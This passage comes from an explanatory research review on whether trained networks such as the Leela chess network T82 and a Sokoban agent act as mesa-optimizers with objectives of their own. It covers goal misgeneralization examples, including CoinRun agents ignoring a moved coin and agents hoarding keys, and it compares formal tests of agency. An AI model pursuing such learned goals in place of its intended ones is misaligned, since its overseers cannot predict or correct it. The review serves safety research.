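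In the queen example, the final policy gives the retreat to c8 about 6.4 times the probability of the mating move. Leela flattens the probabilities a little before searching, which reduces the ratio to about 4. Before the search has tried either move, the second term is therefore about four times larger for the retreat.

To measure the cost, the researchers ran the whole engine with the policy from the final layer and again with the policy from layer 13, keeping the normal value network in both cases. The table shows how often it played the correct first move for different search budgets, counted in positions (nodes):

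| Puzzles | Policy | 1 node | 8 nodes | 32 nodes | 128 nodes | 2,048 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Layer 13 | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Final layer | 100.0% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100.0% |
| Solved | Layer 13 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The scores of 0% and 100% with one node follow from how the researchers defined the two groups. On forgotten puzzles, a search using the final policy needs about 32 nodes to do slightly better than a search using the layer 13 policy does with 8. On solved puzzles, the final policy does better, but even a small search almost removes its advantage.

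To recover a forgotten solution, search depends on the value network rating the position after the first move as winning. The training search still missed the solution in 49 of the forgotten puzzles, in most cases because the value network rated the position after the correct move as losing. A network that plays without external search can't recover solutions this way.

### Where the caution comes from

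Sandmann and colleagues haven't identified the parts of T82 that produce its caution. They measure safety with formulas that people wrote for Stockfish, and these score the board just one move ahead. T82 may represent risk differently, in a way that king safety and threats only roughly match.

A component that suppresses moves can be mistaken for something else, as happened in Maia-3, a network that imitates human play. The post *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* examines head 5 in layer 5, which had looked like a detector for knight forks. Removing the head lowered the raw score of knight forks by 2.78 on average but barely changed the score of pawn forks. It also raised the score of bad, quiet knight moves by 0.78 and of bad knight attacks by 0.27. The head therefore seems to affect the scores of knight moves more generally and to suppress pointless ones. In T82,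 researchers would look for components that suppress risky moves instead.

Forgotten puzzles also appear in four other Leela networks of different sizes and training generations, so they aren't an accident of one training run. But the ablation and steering experiments used only T82. Every layer also rescales its activations in all these networks, and Sandmann and colleagues had no Leela network without this rescaling for comparison.

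Language models have shown similar overrides. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) describes earlier work in which false examples in a prompt could override a correct internal answer at a critical layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the logit lens to trace where language models suppress the correct answer when they count characters.

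## Does a learned planner have an objective of its own?

T82 is sometimes so cautious that it chooses a move its training would have penalised. So a network can learn preferences that differ from what training rewarded, but that doesn't mean T82 has an objective and searches for moves that achieve it. A trained network that searched in this way would be a mesa-optimizer, and the best-studied candidate is the Sokoban agent.

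### Reward, objective and behaviour

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for network parameters that reduce the training error. If it finds a network that is also an optimizer, the paper calls gradient descent the "base optimizer" and the network the "mesa-optimizer".

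Something can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that. The term "optimizer" refers to the whole network and doesn't imply that a small agent has formed inside it.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three objectives:

- The **base objective** is what training uses to score the network. For the Sokoban agent, it is the expected total reward.
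- The **mesa-objective** is what the network itself uses to compare its options, if it does so at all.
- The **behavioural objective** is what an observer would infer from the network's actions. Even a bottle cap has one, though it is only the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

Suppose an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It might search for routes to doors or for routes to red things, and it would earn the same reward either way. The difference would show only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. In symbols, training picks the parameters

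θ* = argmax over θ of E[ *O*_base(π_θ) ]

where the network's policy is

π_θ = argmax over π of E[ *O*_mesa(π | θ) ]

*O*_mesa does not appear in the first line, so training affects the internal objective only through the behaviour it produces.

### Why training might produce a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues expected internal search to be most useful when an agent faces many different situations. They sketch this with a simple model. Let *P* be the total effort that training puts into finding a good policy, *x* the amount of searching the trained network does for itself in each situation, and *f*(*x*) the training effort needed to produce a network that can do this. If *N* situations each need a different policy, the total effort that goes into each one is

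(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose *P* = 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = 20*x*, so *x* can be at most 50. With 10 situations, a network that never searches gets 1,000 / 10 = 100 units per situation, while one that searches as much as possible gets 50. With 1,000 situations, the network that never searches gets 1 unit per situation and the other still gets 50, because training effort spent on rules of thumb is divided between situations, while a search procedure can be used in full in each one.

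They also expected a preference for simple solutions to favour search, because a procedure for solving mazes is shorter than a list of turns for each maze. Memory should also help, by letting a network save unfinished work. A limit on computing time should discourage search, since it favours answers worked out during training.

The Sokoban agent fits these conditions well. It trained on 900,000 levels, uses the same kernels on every square, and carries its plan from one step to the next. T82 also encounters a very wide variety of positions, but it must finish its calculation within 15 layers and start again on the next move.

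Chess was one of their main examples. They thought a network trained to play it well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Networks now play at grandmaster level in a single forward pass, and T82 looks ahead in some positions, but nobody has shown that any of them searches a tree.

### Networks that already have a search around them

A built-in search may reduce the need for a learned one, as Hubinger and colleagues argue about Monte Carlo tree search. If the network inside AlphaZero or Leela also searched, it would repeat the external search's work with less time and a less reliable model of the game.

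However, these networks are trained to imitate the search's results, so training can still reward internal calculation that the external search will later repeat. T82's look-ahead suggests that this incentive has some effect.

Another view is that such a network is a compressed record of search results, which saves the program from repeating old work. The objective then belongs to the program as a whole. With enough time, the search would reach finished games and score them by the rules, so the network's mistakes would stop mattering. Leela solved almost all the forgotten puzzles when it searched 2,048 positions, which fits this view. But no real search can follow most chess positions to the end of the game, so the network's judgements still affect what the program plays.

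The record can't be a literal list of answers, because almost every game soon reaches a position that never appeared in training. A small internal search might be an efficient way to compress such a record, so calling the network a cache doesn't rule out a mesa-optimizer. The stronger reason to doubt that T82 contains one is that, although its value estimate predicts the result of the game, no experiment has shown the policy using that estimate to choose between lines of play.

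### The claim about the Sokoban agent

The Sokoban agent has no external search. A team that made its own copy of the agent released it for others to study and, in the 2024 forum post *Pacing outside the box*, called it a mesa-optimizer. The evidence for this at that point was mostly that the agent played better with more time to think.

After analysing the weights, Taufeeque and colleagues made the stronger claim that their results settle whether "agentic" mesa-optimizers exist. They add "agentic" because other researchers had already argued that some transformers learn to carry out linear regression internally, which doesn't involve acting in the world.

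Their case depends on the path channels, whose activations mark the direction in which a box will leave each square. They compare these activations to a Q function, which in reinforcement learning estimates the future reward from taking an action in a particular situation. An activation in a "box-right" channel similarly corresponds to the action of pushing right when a box is on a particular square. Targets raise the activation and obstacles lower it, and these effects spread along the route. The network then selects the direction with the strongest activation.

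But the activations differ from the training reward in one respect. This copy of the agent lost 0.1 for every step, ten times the penalty in Bush and colleagues' version. Suppose only one box is left, and it can reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. Assume each square takes one step. The player earns 1 for placing the box and 10 for finishing the level, so the two routes are worth

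11 − 7 × 0.1 = 10.3

11 − 13 × 0.1 = 9.7

A Q function that matched the reward would be 0.6 higher for the first push on the short route than for the first push on the long one. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the path activations don't reflect this difference at all. The agent usually takes the shorter route anyway, because the network finishes representing it sooner. If each route grows by one square from both ends in every round of computation, a 7-square route is complete after four rounds and a 13-square route after seven. By then the short route has suppressed the other.

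Long routes fade on very large boards. The researchers treat this as a failure to generalise from small boards, although it also looks a little like a penalty for distance.

### Making the agent take the longer route

If the preference for short routes comes from a race, giving the long route a head start should reverse it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with one 7-square and one 13-square route. Before the agent's first step, they wrote most of both routes into the network's hidden state, leaving the network to fill in only the last few squares.

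| Squares missing from the 13-square route | Squares missing from the 7-square route | Route the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 13 squares |
| 3 | 2 | 7 squares |

When both routes had two squares left to draw, the network chose the longer one because the kernels for going straight gave it a stronger activation where it reached the target. When the longer route had one more square left to draw than the shorter one, the network chose the shorter one. The choice depended on how much of each route was left to draw and on the strength of the activations, rather than on how far the box had to travel.

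This demonstration uses only one level and an edited state that the agent would rarely produce by itself. The same preference might explain why Bush and colleagues' agent sometimes ignored a shortcut that opened during play. A long route that is already complete might suppress a shorter one before the network finishes planning the shorter one, although nobody has tested this explanation.

The network may also represent distance in its value head, which predicts the total future reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think this head probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network's reward estimate includes a penalty for long plans, but the process that chooses the route does not use that penalty.

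### Does the agent meet the definition?

By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the agent needs a set of candidates, a way of comparing them and an explicit objective.

For a single box, the planner compares candidate routes and chooses one through a winner-takes-all step. Nobody has found a similar step that compares complete solutions for all four boxes.

The objective is harder to identify. Activation strength works like a score, since it determines which route survives, but the same activations also represent the route. No known part of the network scores a finished plan. In an ordinary planning program, a programmer can change the objective without changing the search, for example by adding a penalty for crossing some squares. In the Sokoban network, the preferences for targets and for short, unblocked routes are part of the process that constructs the routes.

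A supporter of the claim could reply that requiring a separate scoring function is too strict. Hubinger and colleagues count human brains as mesa-optimizers, although nobody has found such a function in one. On this view, what matters is that the agent works out routes on boards it has never seen, takes distant obstacles into account when making earlier choices, and follows the route it selects, none of which a bottle cap does.

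A sceptic could answer that water poured into a maze also reaches the exit by the shortest path first, without representing an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues take the missing step cost as a difference between the agent's learned values and its reward, but it supports the sceptic equally well. If the activations don't reflect the reward from following a route, perhaps they just represent the route.

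Some of this disagreement comes from how "mesa-optimizer" is defined. In slides for a 2026 talk, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer. They don't require the goal to be explicit, and they say they found "sort of a value function". A loose definition can include very simple systems. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls its maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because the network can connect any two points, but adds that such a narrow range of goals makes it a poor model of more capable mesa-optimizers.

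The Sokoban agent has learned to search over routes for single boxes, with "connect this box to a target" as something close to an objective. The evidence that it explicitly represents an objective for the whole level is much weaker. That evidence would be more convincing if researchers could edit one part of the network to make the agent rank routes by a different standard, such as avoiding one side of the board, while the rest of the network built routes as before.

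### Capable agents with the wrong goal

An agent can also pursue an unintended goal without being a mesa-optimizer. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past it to the end.

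Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it were maximising a different reward. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it wherever it was placed.

In another experiment, an agent learned to treat a subgoal as if it were valuable in itself. It earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. A chess network that kept taking queens when this lost the game would be making a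 similar mistake. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that training might favour such shortcuts because an agent that directly values a useful intermediate result doesn't have to work out each time why it is useful.

The CoinRun agent also didn't have one consistent goal. Like many agents trained with reinforcement learning, it has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values when the agent stood next to the wall at the end of the level. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, so neither had learned to value the coin. The Sokoban network would have a similar but milder mismatch if its value head counts distance while its route selection ignores it.

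Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. They identified the goals from behaviour and did not look for a search or an objective inside the network.

### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later examined the internals of one of these networks. The network controls a mouse in a maze, and it learned from mazes where the cheese was always in a 5 by 5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner. The paper examined about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner separate at some point.

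Using three distances, the researchers could predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, so cheese that looks close attracts the mouse even when the path is long. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

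About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels track the cheese. Replacing the activations in these channels with activations from a maze where the cheese was in a different place changed the mouse's most likely action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the action in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the cheese position they encode.

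Mini and colleagues could often redirect the mouse by changing a single activation out of the 32,768 in that layer. They set one point in one channel to a large positive value, and the mouse went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner.

The researchers measured their control over the mouse by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to a square. Across all the squares in 13 by 13 mazes, this measure averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, these figures would mean that the mouse took every step correctly about 1.3% and 2.6% of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

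The researchers also added and subtracted whole patterns of activation. They took the difference between the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar pattern linked to the top-right corner drew the mouse to that corner, while subtracting it had no effect.

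Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. But an edit that makes the mouse walk to an empty square may have changed the network's representation of where the cheese is, without changing how strongly the network tends to move toward cheese. They found that subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. They did not test whether the network compares possible routes. So researchers can move this network's target but have not shown that the network searches. The Sokoban agent does something close to a search, but it has no clearly separate objective.

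### Predicting which goals carry over

If goals depend on training, we might be able to predict them from an agent's training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects in small mazes. Each object had a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned a second goal afterwards. The researchers then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. They put each pair in a maze and recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 attempts.

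The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and predicted its choices with

Pr(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of *A* − score of *B*))

If *A* scores 1 more than *B*, the agent should choose *A* over *B* about 73% of the time. If *B* also scores 1 more than *C*, the agent should choose *A* over *C* about 88% of the time. For pairs not used to fit the scores, this method correctly predicted the more popular object 89.7% of the time. Training had not required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently.

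Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second, even if the second goal didn't share them. When the two goals shared a feature, its value increased, and the new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have.

To predict such effects, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It gives each feature a value and simulates how training changes these values. In the simplest version, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the goal's value to a fixed level by sharing the increase equally among its features.

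Suppose that level is 4 and every feature starts at 0. Training on a red cross gives 2 to "red" and 2 to "cross". If the next goal is a black cross, it is already worth 2 because of its shape. Training adds the missing 2, with 1 going to "black" and 1 to "cross". The values are now:

| Feature | After the red cross | After the black cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 |
| Cross | 2 | 3 |
| Black | 0 | 1 |

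A black cross is worth 4, but a red cross is worth 5, so the simulated agent prefers its old goal to the one it has just trained on. If the goals came in the opposite order, it would prefer the black cross.

The full method also allows some features to gain value faster than others and training on one feature to affect another. With 57 fitted numbers shared by 298 agents, it predicted the agents' choices better than the simpler alternatives. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it also worked on agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order effects like the one in this example account for little of the overall variation. The experiments used one network design and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals.

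The feature values are part of Brown and Young's model of the agents, and nobody has located them inside the networks. An agent that chooses consistently has a well-defined behavioural objective, even if it does not search for anything or store the scores that predict its choices.

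## Why does an internal planner fall short of full agency?

A system that chooses consistently behaves as if it had a goal, and some accounts of agency require little more than that. Others also require that the system would act differently if its actions had different effects, or that it represents itself as part of the world. Whether something counts as an agent also depends on whether we consider one component, such as the attention head L12H12, a whole network, such as T82, or an engine that adds an external search.

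Agency has never had a settled definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the idea of a spectrum of agency to Wooldridge and Jennings, who described a weak and a stronger notion in 1995. Under the weak notion, an agent acts autonomously, interacts with other agents, responds to its environment and takes initiative. The stronger notion adds properties such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Several other accounts give tests that are easier to apply to a network.

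### Predicting a system by its goals

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that a system really does have beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by adopting the intentional stance. To do this, we assume that the system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. One of his examples is a chess computer that won't take a knight because it "knows" that it would later lose a rook.

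This test has to exclude something, or everything would be an agent. Supposing that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds no predictive power, because we already knew it would stay put. The intentional stance adds a lot of predictive power in chess. Dennett notes that a typical position offers very many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering for a player who wants to win.

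Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal that it pursues with some degree of competence. Let *D* be the probability that the device descriptions together give to the observed actions, and *A* the probability that the agent descriptions give. If both kinds of system are equally likely at the start, then

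P(agent) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the cell in front of it. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, the natural log of *A* was −11.31 and that of *D* was −18.16. The gap is 6.85, so

P(agent) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−6.85) ≈ 0.999

Orseau and colleagues classified a triangle that ran in circles or followed the walls as a device. They still classified a triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon, though 36 would have been enough. They call the probability subjective because it depends on which rules and goals the observer considers and how likely the observer thinks each one is beforehand.

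MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. For a single decision with *n* options, their measure is

MEG = max E[ log π*ᵤ*(action) − log(1/*n*) ]

Here π*ᵤ* is a model of how a system with goal *u* would act. Each level of success has one such model, which is as random as that level allows. E is the average over the system's real actions, and the maximum selects the model that best predicts them.

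Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also does so 80% of the time, so the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the measure reflects only how unlikely the result is to be an accident. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system for a goal it can't affect.

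### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper argues that looking only at what a system does can mislead. For example, a rock might happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

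Their main example is another mouse looking for cheese, this time on ice. The mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that someone changes the game so that the cheese is usually on the left. The two chances swap, and a mouse that knows this should start choosing left. If it does, it chose right before because of where that led.

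Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, they hold that, in general, a trained reinforcement learning policy with frozen parameters is not an agent, but the training process that produced it is.

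MacDermott and colleagues point out two drawbacks of this approach. It gives only a yes-or-no answer, and someone has to decide in advance which variables in the causal model describe mechanisms.

Kenton and colleagues also mention a more demanding account by Richard Ngo, from *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Ngo lists six traits and treats each as a matter of degree:

- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
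- **Planning:** it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between them by the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale:** its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- **Coherence:** its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

### Component, network and engine

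L12H12 does badly on all these tests. It often moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's, and this short mechanical description predicts its behavior about as well as anything else known. Adding that it "wants" to win would not improve the prediction, just as attributing a desire to the lectern would not. The same is true of a path channel in the Sokoban network, which marks where a box will go, and of the known queen features in chess networks, which mark threats and exchanges.

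A whole network is different from a planner inside one. Orseau and colleagues say that the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, strongly invites the intentional stance when run without tree search, even though it only reacts to its input. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state.

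On the 10,000 puzzles described earlier, someone who always predicted that T82 would find the solution would have been right nearly nine times in ten. The same prediction about Leela with search would almost always have been right.

The knight sacrifice on g6 shows how MacDermott and colleagues' measure could apply to a single position. T82 gives the winning move a probability of 71%. Suppose there are 30 legal moves, and the other 29 are equally bad. The best model then gives each of those 1%, and the score is

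0.71 ln 0.71 + 0.29 ln 0.01 + ln 30 ≈ 1.82

out of a maximum of ln 30 ≈ 3.40. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published the measure for T82.

Kenton and colleagues' test gives different results for the network and the engine. Suppose the rules changed so that the player who gives checkmate loses. In a position with a mate in one, T82 alone would still choose the mate, because its input cannot represent the new rule. An external search using the new rules would try the mate, score the finished game as a loss and consider other moves. So the engine would adapt without retraining, at least near the end of the game. Earlier in the game, it would still depend on a value network trained under the old rules.

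The programmers would have to give the search the new rules, but people also need to know about a change before they can adapt to it. If the developers repeated the training process under the new rules, the network would change too, so by this test the training process is the clearest agent.

The Sokoban agent is a harder case because it found another route when Bush and colleagues blocked its path with a new wall. But the wall appeared in its input, and the same frozen network produced the new route, so its policy had not changed. A stricter test would swap the effects of two actions without changing the picture, so that "left" moved the player right. The kernels that represent the effects of each push stay fixed after training, so they would probably keep predicting the old effects. The agent might conceivably use its memory to correct for the mismatch, but no published experiment seems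 to have tested this.

The table applies the criteria to each system. "Measured" means an experiment bears directly on the answer, and "inferred" means the answer follows from the system's design or from what researchers have failed to find.

| Criterion | One component | T82 | Sokoban agent | Leela with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goal predicts its behaviour well | No (inferred) | Usually, in chess (measured) | Usually, in Sokoban (measured) | Nearly always, in chess puzzles (measured) |
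| It adapts if its actions have new effects | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) | Partly, if given the new rules (inferred) |
| It plans | Supplies part of a plan (measured) | Looks ahead in some positions (measured) | Yes, at least for single boxes (measured) | Yes (inferred) |
| It chooses by the value of outcomes | No (inferred) | Unproven | Partly (measured) | Yes (inferred) |
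| Its parts work towards one plan | Does not apply | Not always (measured) | Mostly (measured) | More than T82's (measured) |
| It keeps a plan from one move to the next | L12H12 no, path channels yes | No (inferred) | Yes (measured) | Not from the network alone (inferred) |
| It considers effects outside the game | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| It represents itself | None found | None found | Only the player on the board (measured) | None found |

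### Components that plan and components that decide

A component that works out a good plan doesn't necessarily control what the network does. The forgotten puzzles are the clearest evidence, because in many of them look-ahead supports the winning move but T82 plays a different one. In the puzzle where Black can force mate by taking on f1, cutting L12H12's key connection made the mating move less likely, but T82's first choice was a queen retreat with or without the cut.

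If T82 always plays its first choice, L12H12 does not affect the result in this position. By MacDermott and colleagues' measure, L12H12's goal-directedness towards winning would be zero here, even though it carries the right information. In other positions it changes the move, so its influence varies with the rest of the network.

The Sokoban agent has a similar division. The channels with almost complete control over the next action contain no plan beyond that move. The box-movement channels hold the longer routes but have somewhat less control. Researchers edited these channels in groups, so a single path channel probably has even less. No known component of either network both holds a complete plan and determines whether the network follows it.

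### A world that ends at the board

The other shortfalls follow mostly from how people built these systems. The version of T82 that Jenner and colleagues studied takes as input twelve 8 by 8 grids, one for each type of piece on each side, and a few values for facts such as castling rights. It outputs a 64 by 64 table of scores, one for each pair of squares. The program then removes the illegal moves and turns the remaining scores into probabilities.

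T82 receives no input about who the opponent is, whether the game matters or what will happen afterwards, and it has no output that could affect these things. It could still contain some computation unrelated to chess. But training on chess positions would not favor a representation of the outside world, and T82 could not act on one.

Dennett's discussion of the thermostat suggests that the meaning of a device's internal state depends on how richly the device is connected to the world. A thermostat's simplest "belief" is that something is too high or too low. If the same device were connected to a water tank or a train, that state would be about water or speed instead, so the thermostat has too few connections to the world to give the state much meaning. If it had more senses and more ways to act, it would suit fewer other jobs, and its states would be more definitely about heating a room.

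T82 falls somewhere in between. It represents chess in detail but has very little connection to anything else. Its representation of a rook on h4 fits chess so closely that it would be hard to reuse for another purpose, but nothing in T82 distinguishes a rook in a tournament game from one in a puzzle file.

There is also little room for a self. The input encoding labels each piece as the player's or the opponent's and rotates the board so that the player to move is always on the same side. In self-play, the program runs the network for both players, so the network favours White on one turn and Black on the next. T82 must represent the safety of the player's king, but losing the king ends the game without affecting the network.

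The Sokoban agent represents the figure it moves, including where that figure will go. But the figure is only an object in the puzzle, and the network plans box routes even when the figure is missing. Nobody has found a part of the network that represents the network itself, though researchers haven't searched very hard and a fifth of the agent's channels have no label. The case against self-representation therefore depends on how little the agent would gain from it, because none of its actions can switch the network off, copy it or protect it.

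### Subgoals that depend on the rest of the network

A subgoal inside a larger system usually needs to be dropped when circumstances change. Someone who sets out to buy bread for dinner should stop if a friend brings some. In the Sokoban network, a route to one target is this kind of subgoal because it lasts only while the surrounding activations support it.

In the dead-end experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues, the bad route survived without this control because it had no check of its own. The same kernels extend good routes and erase bad ones, so the control is not a separate supervising component.

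Is such a subgoal different in kind from a free-standing goal, or only weaker? MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that helps with this question. Let *D* be a decision, *T* the final outcome and *S* something that happens in between. If *D* and *T* are independent once *S* is known, then

MEG towards *T* ≤ MEG towards *S*

When a decision can affect the final outcome only through an intermediate result *S*, a rational agent always prefers the same values of *S*. From outside, this looks just like valuing *S* for its own sake, so the system looks at least as goal-directed towards *S* as towards the final outcome. For this reason, *S* is called a "pseudo-terminal goal".

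In chess, how a position was reached doesn't affect the result, apart from rules that depend on earlier positions. But the value of winning the queen depends on how a player wins it and what else happens on the board. In the Légal trap, Black loses by taking the queen, but taking it would be correct if one of Black's pawns stood on a different square. Winning the queen should therefore be worth pursuing only sometimes, and an observer could use the exceptions to tell a subgoal from a final goal.

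The two can therefore look identical for a long time. In the experiment with keys and chests, they visibly differed only when there were more keys than chests.

Looking inside a network could reveal the difference sooner. A component with a goal of its own should keep working towards it after the rest of the network has dropped it, and should find another way to reach it if the first is blocked. Nobody has found this in T82 or the Sokoban agent. When the Sokoban network erases a route, activations elsewhere on the board build the replacement, and the old route does not restore itself. L12H12 has fixed weights, so it can't learn when its output is overridden.

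So the two cases differ in what keeps the goal going, even when behaviour doesn't show it. But there could be many cases in between. A component might resist a weak signal to stop but yield to a strong one, and training could make it more or less resistant.

### The case for calling them agents

Finding mechanical parts inside a network doesn't show that it isn't an agent. Dennett answers a similar objection with imaginary Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They wouldn't need to think of a stockbroker as wanting to buy shares, but they would miss a real pattern, because countless different movements of fingers and vocal cords could place the same order. Similarly, a full account of T82's attention heads could leave out the fact that it tends to choose winning moves in very different kinds of positions.

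Requiring each component to be an agent also seems too strict, since nobody requires this of the parts of a human brain. The fairer comparison is between a whole person and a whole network or engine, and there T82's lack of memory may matter less than it seems, because the board keeps a record of what has happened so far. After the knight sacrifice and the pawn's capture, T82 receives the new position and can find the rook mate from there. It can even continue plans it would not have started. In the forgotten puzzles, it finds the player's later moves once the earlier ones are on the board.

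The Sokoban agent has a better claim to agency because it stores its plan. Although it sees the whole board at every step, it solves far fewer levels when researchers clear the stored values in its path channels. It also revises its plan, giving up a nearby target when using it would make the level unsolvable. Under the weak notion of agency, it lacks only the ability to interact with other agents, and Sokoban has no other agents.

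These are good reasons to say that the Sokoban agent and the chess engine are agents within their games, but a goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar situations may fail in new ones. Before anyone moved the coin, the goal of reaching it would have predicted the CoinRun agent's behaviour very well. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has the same weakness, and suggest that understanding a network's internal algorithm could help identify goals that hold up in new situations. They hope to apply the measure to networks' hidden states, which might eventually let researchers score a component directly.

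Ngo's stricter list is more useful for judging danger, because a system that can't represent or affect anything beyond a board can't pursue goals beyond it. Adding external search makes Leela a much better planner and lets it adapt to some rule changes, but its plans still consist entirely of chess moves.

### What carries over to language models

Language models also represent some of their future output. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studies this with rhyming couplets, where a model might end the second line with "night" if the first ends in "fright". The paper tests whether 14 models from three families use a representation of the rhyme at the line break, before they write any of the second line.

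In the larger models, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui replaced those activations, in every layer, with activations from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme 67% of the time. In the other 13 models, it switched at most 7% of the time, and most of those models depended instead on the last word of the first line. In Gemma, five attention heads accounted for most of the effect.

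The study covers one task and uses five pairs of prompts for the patching. On ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

This, together with the results from games, makes it reasonable to look for hidden planning in language models, but a successful probe is not enough to establish it. None of these results shows that language models in general plan this way or have goals of their own, and Jenner and colleagues warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from chess. T82's limits are not reassuring either, because many of them come from its narrow input and output, while a language model working as an agent can read a record of its earlier actions and use other software to act.
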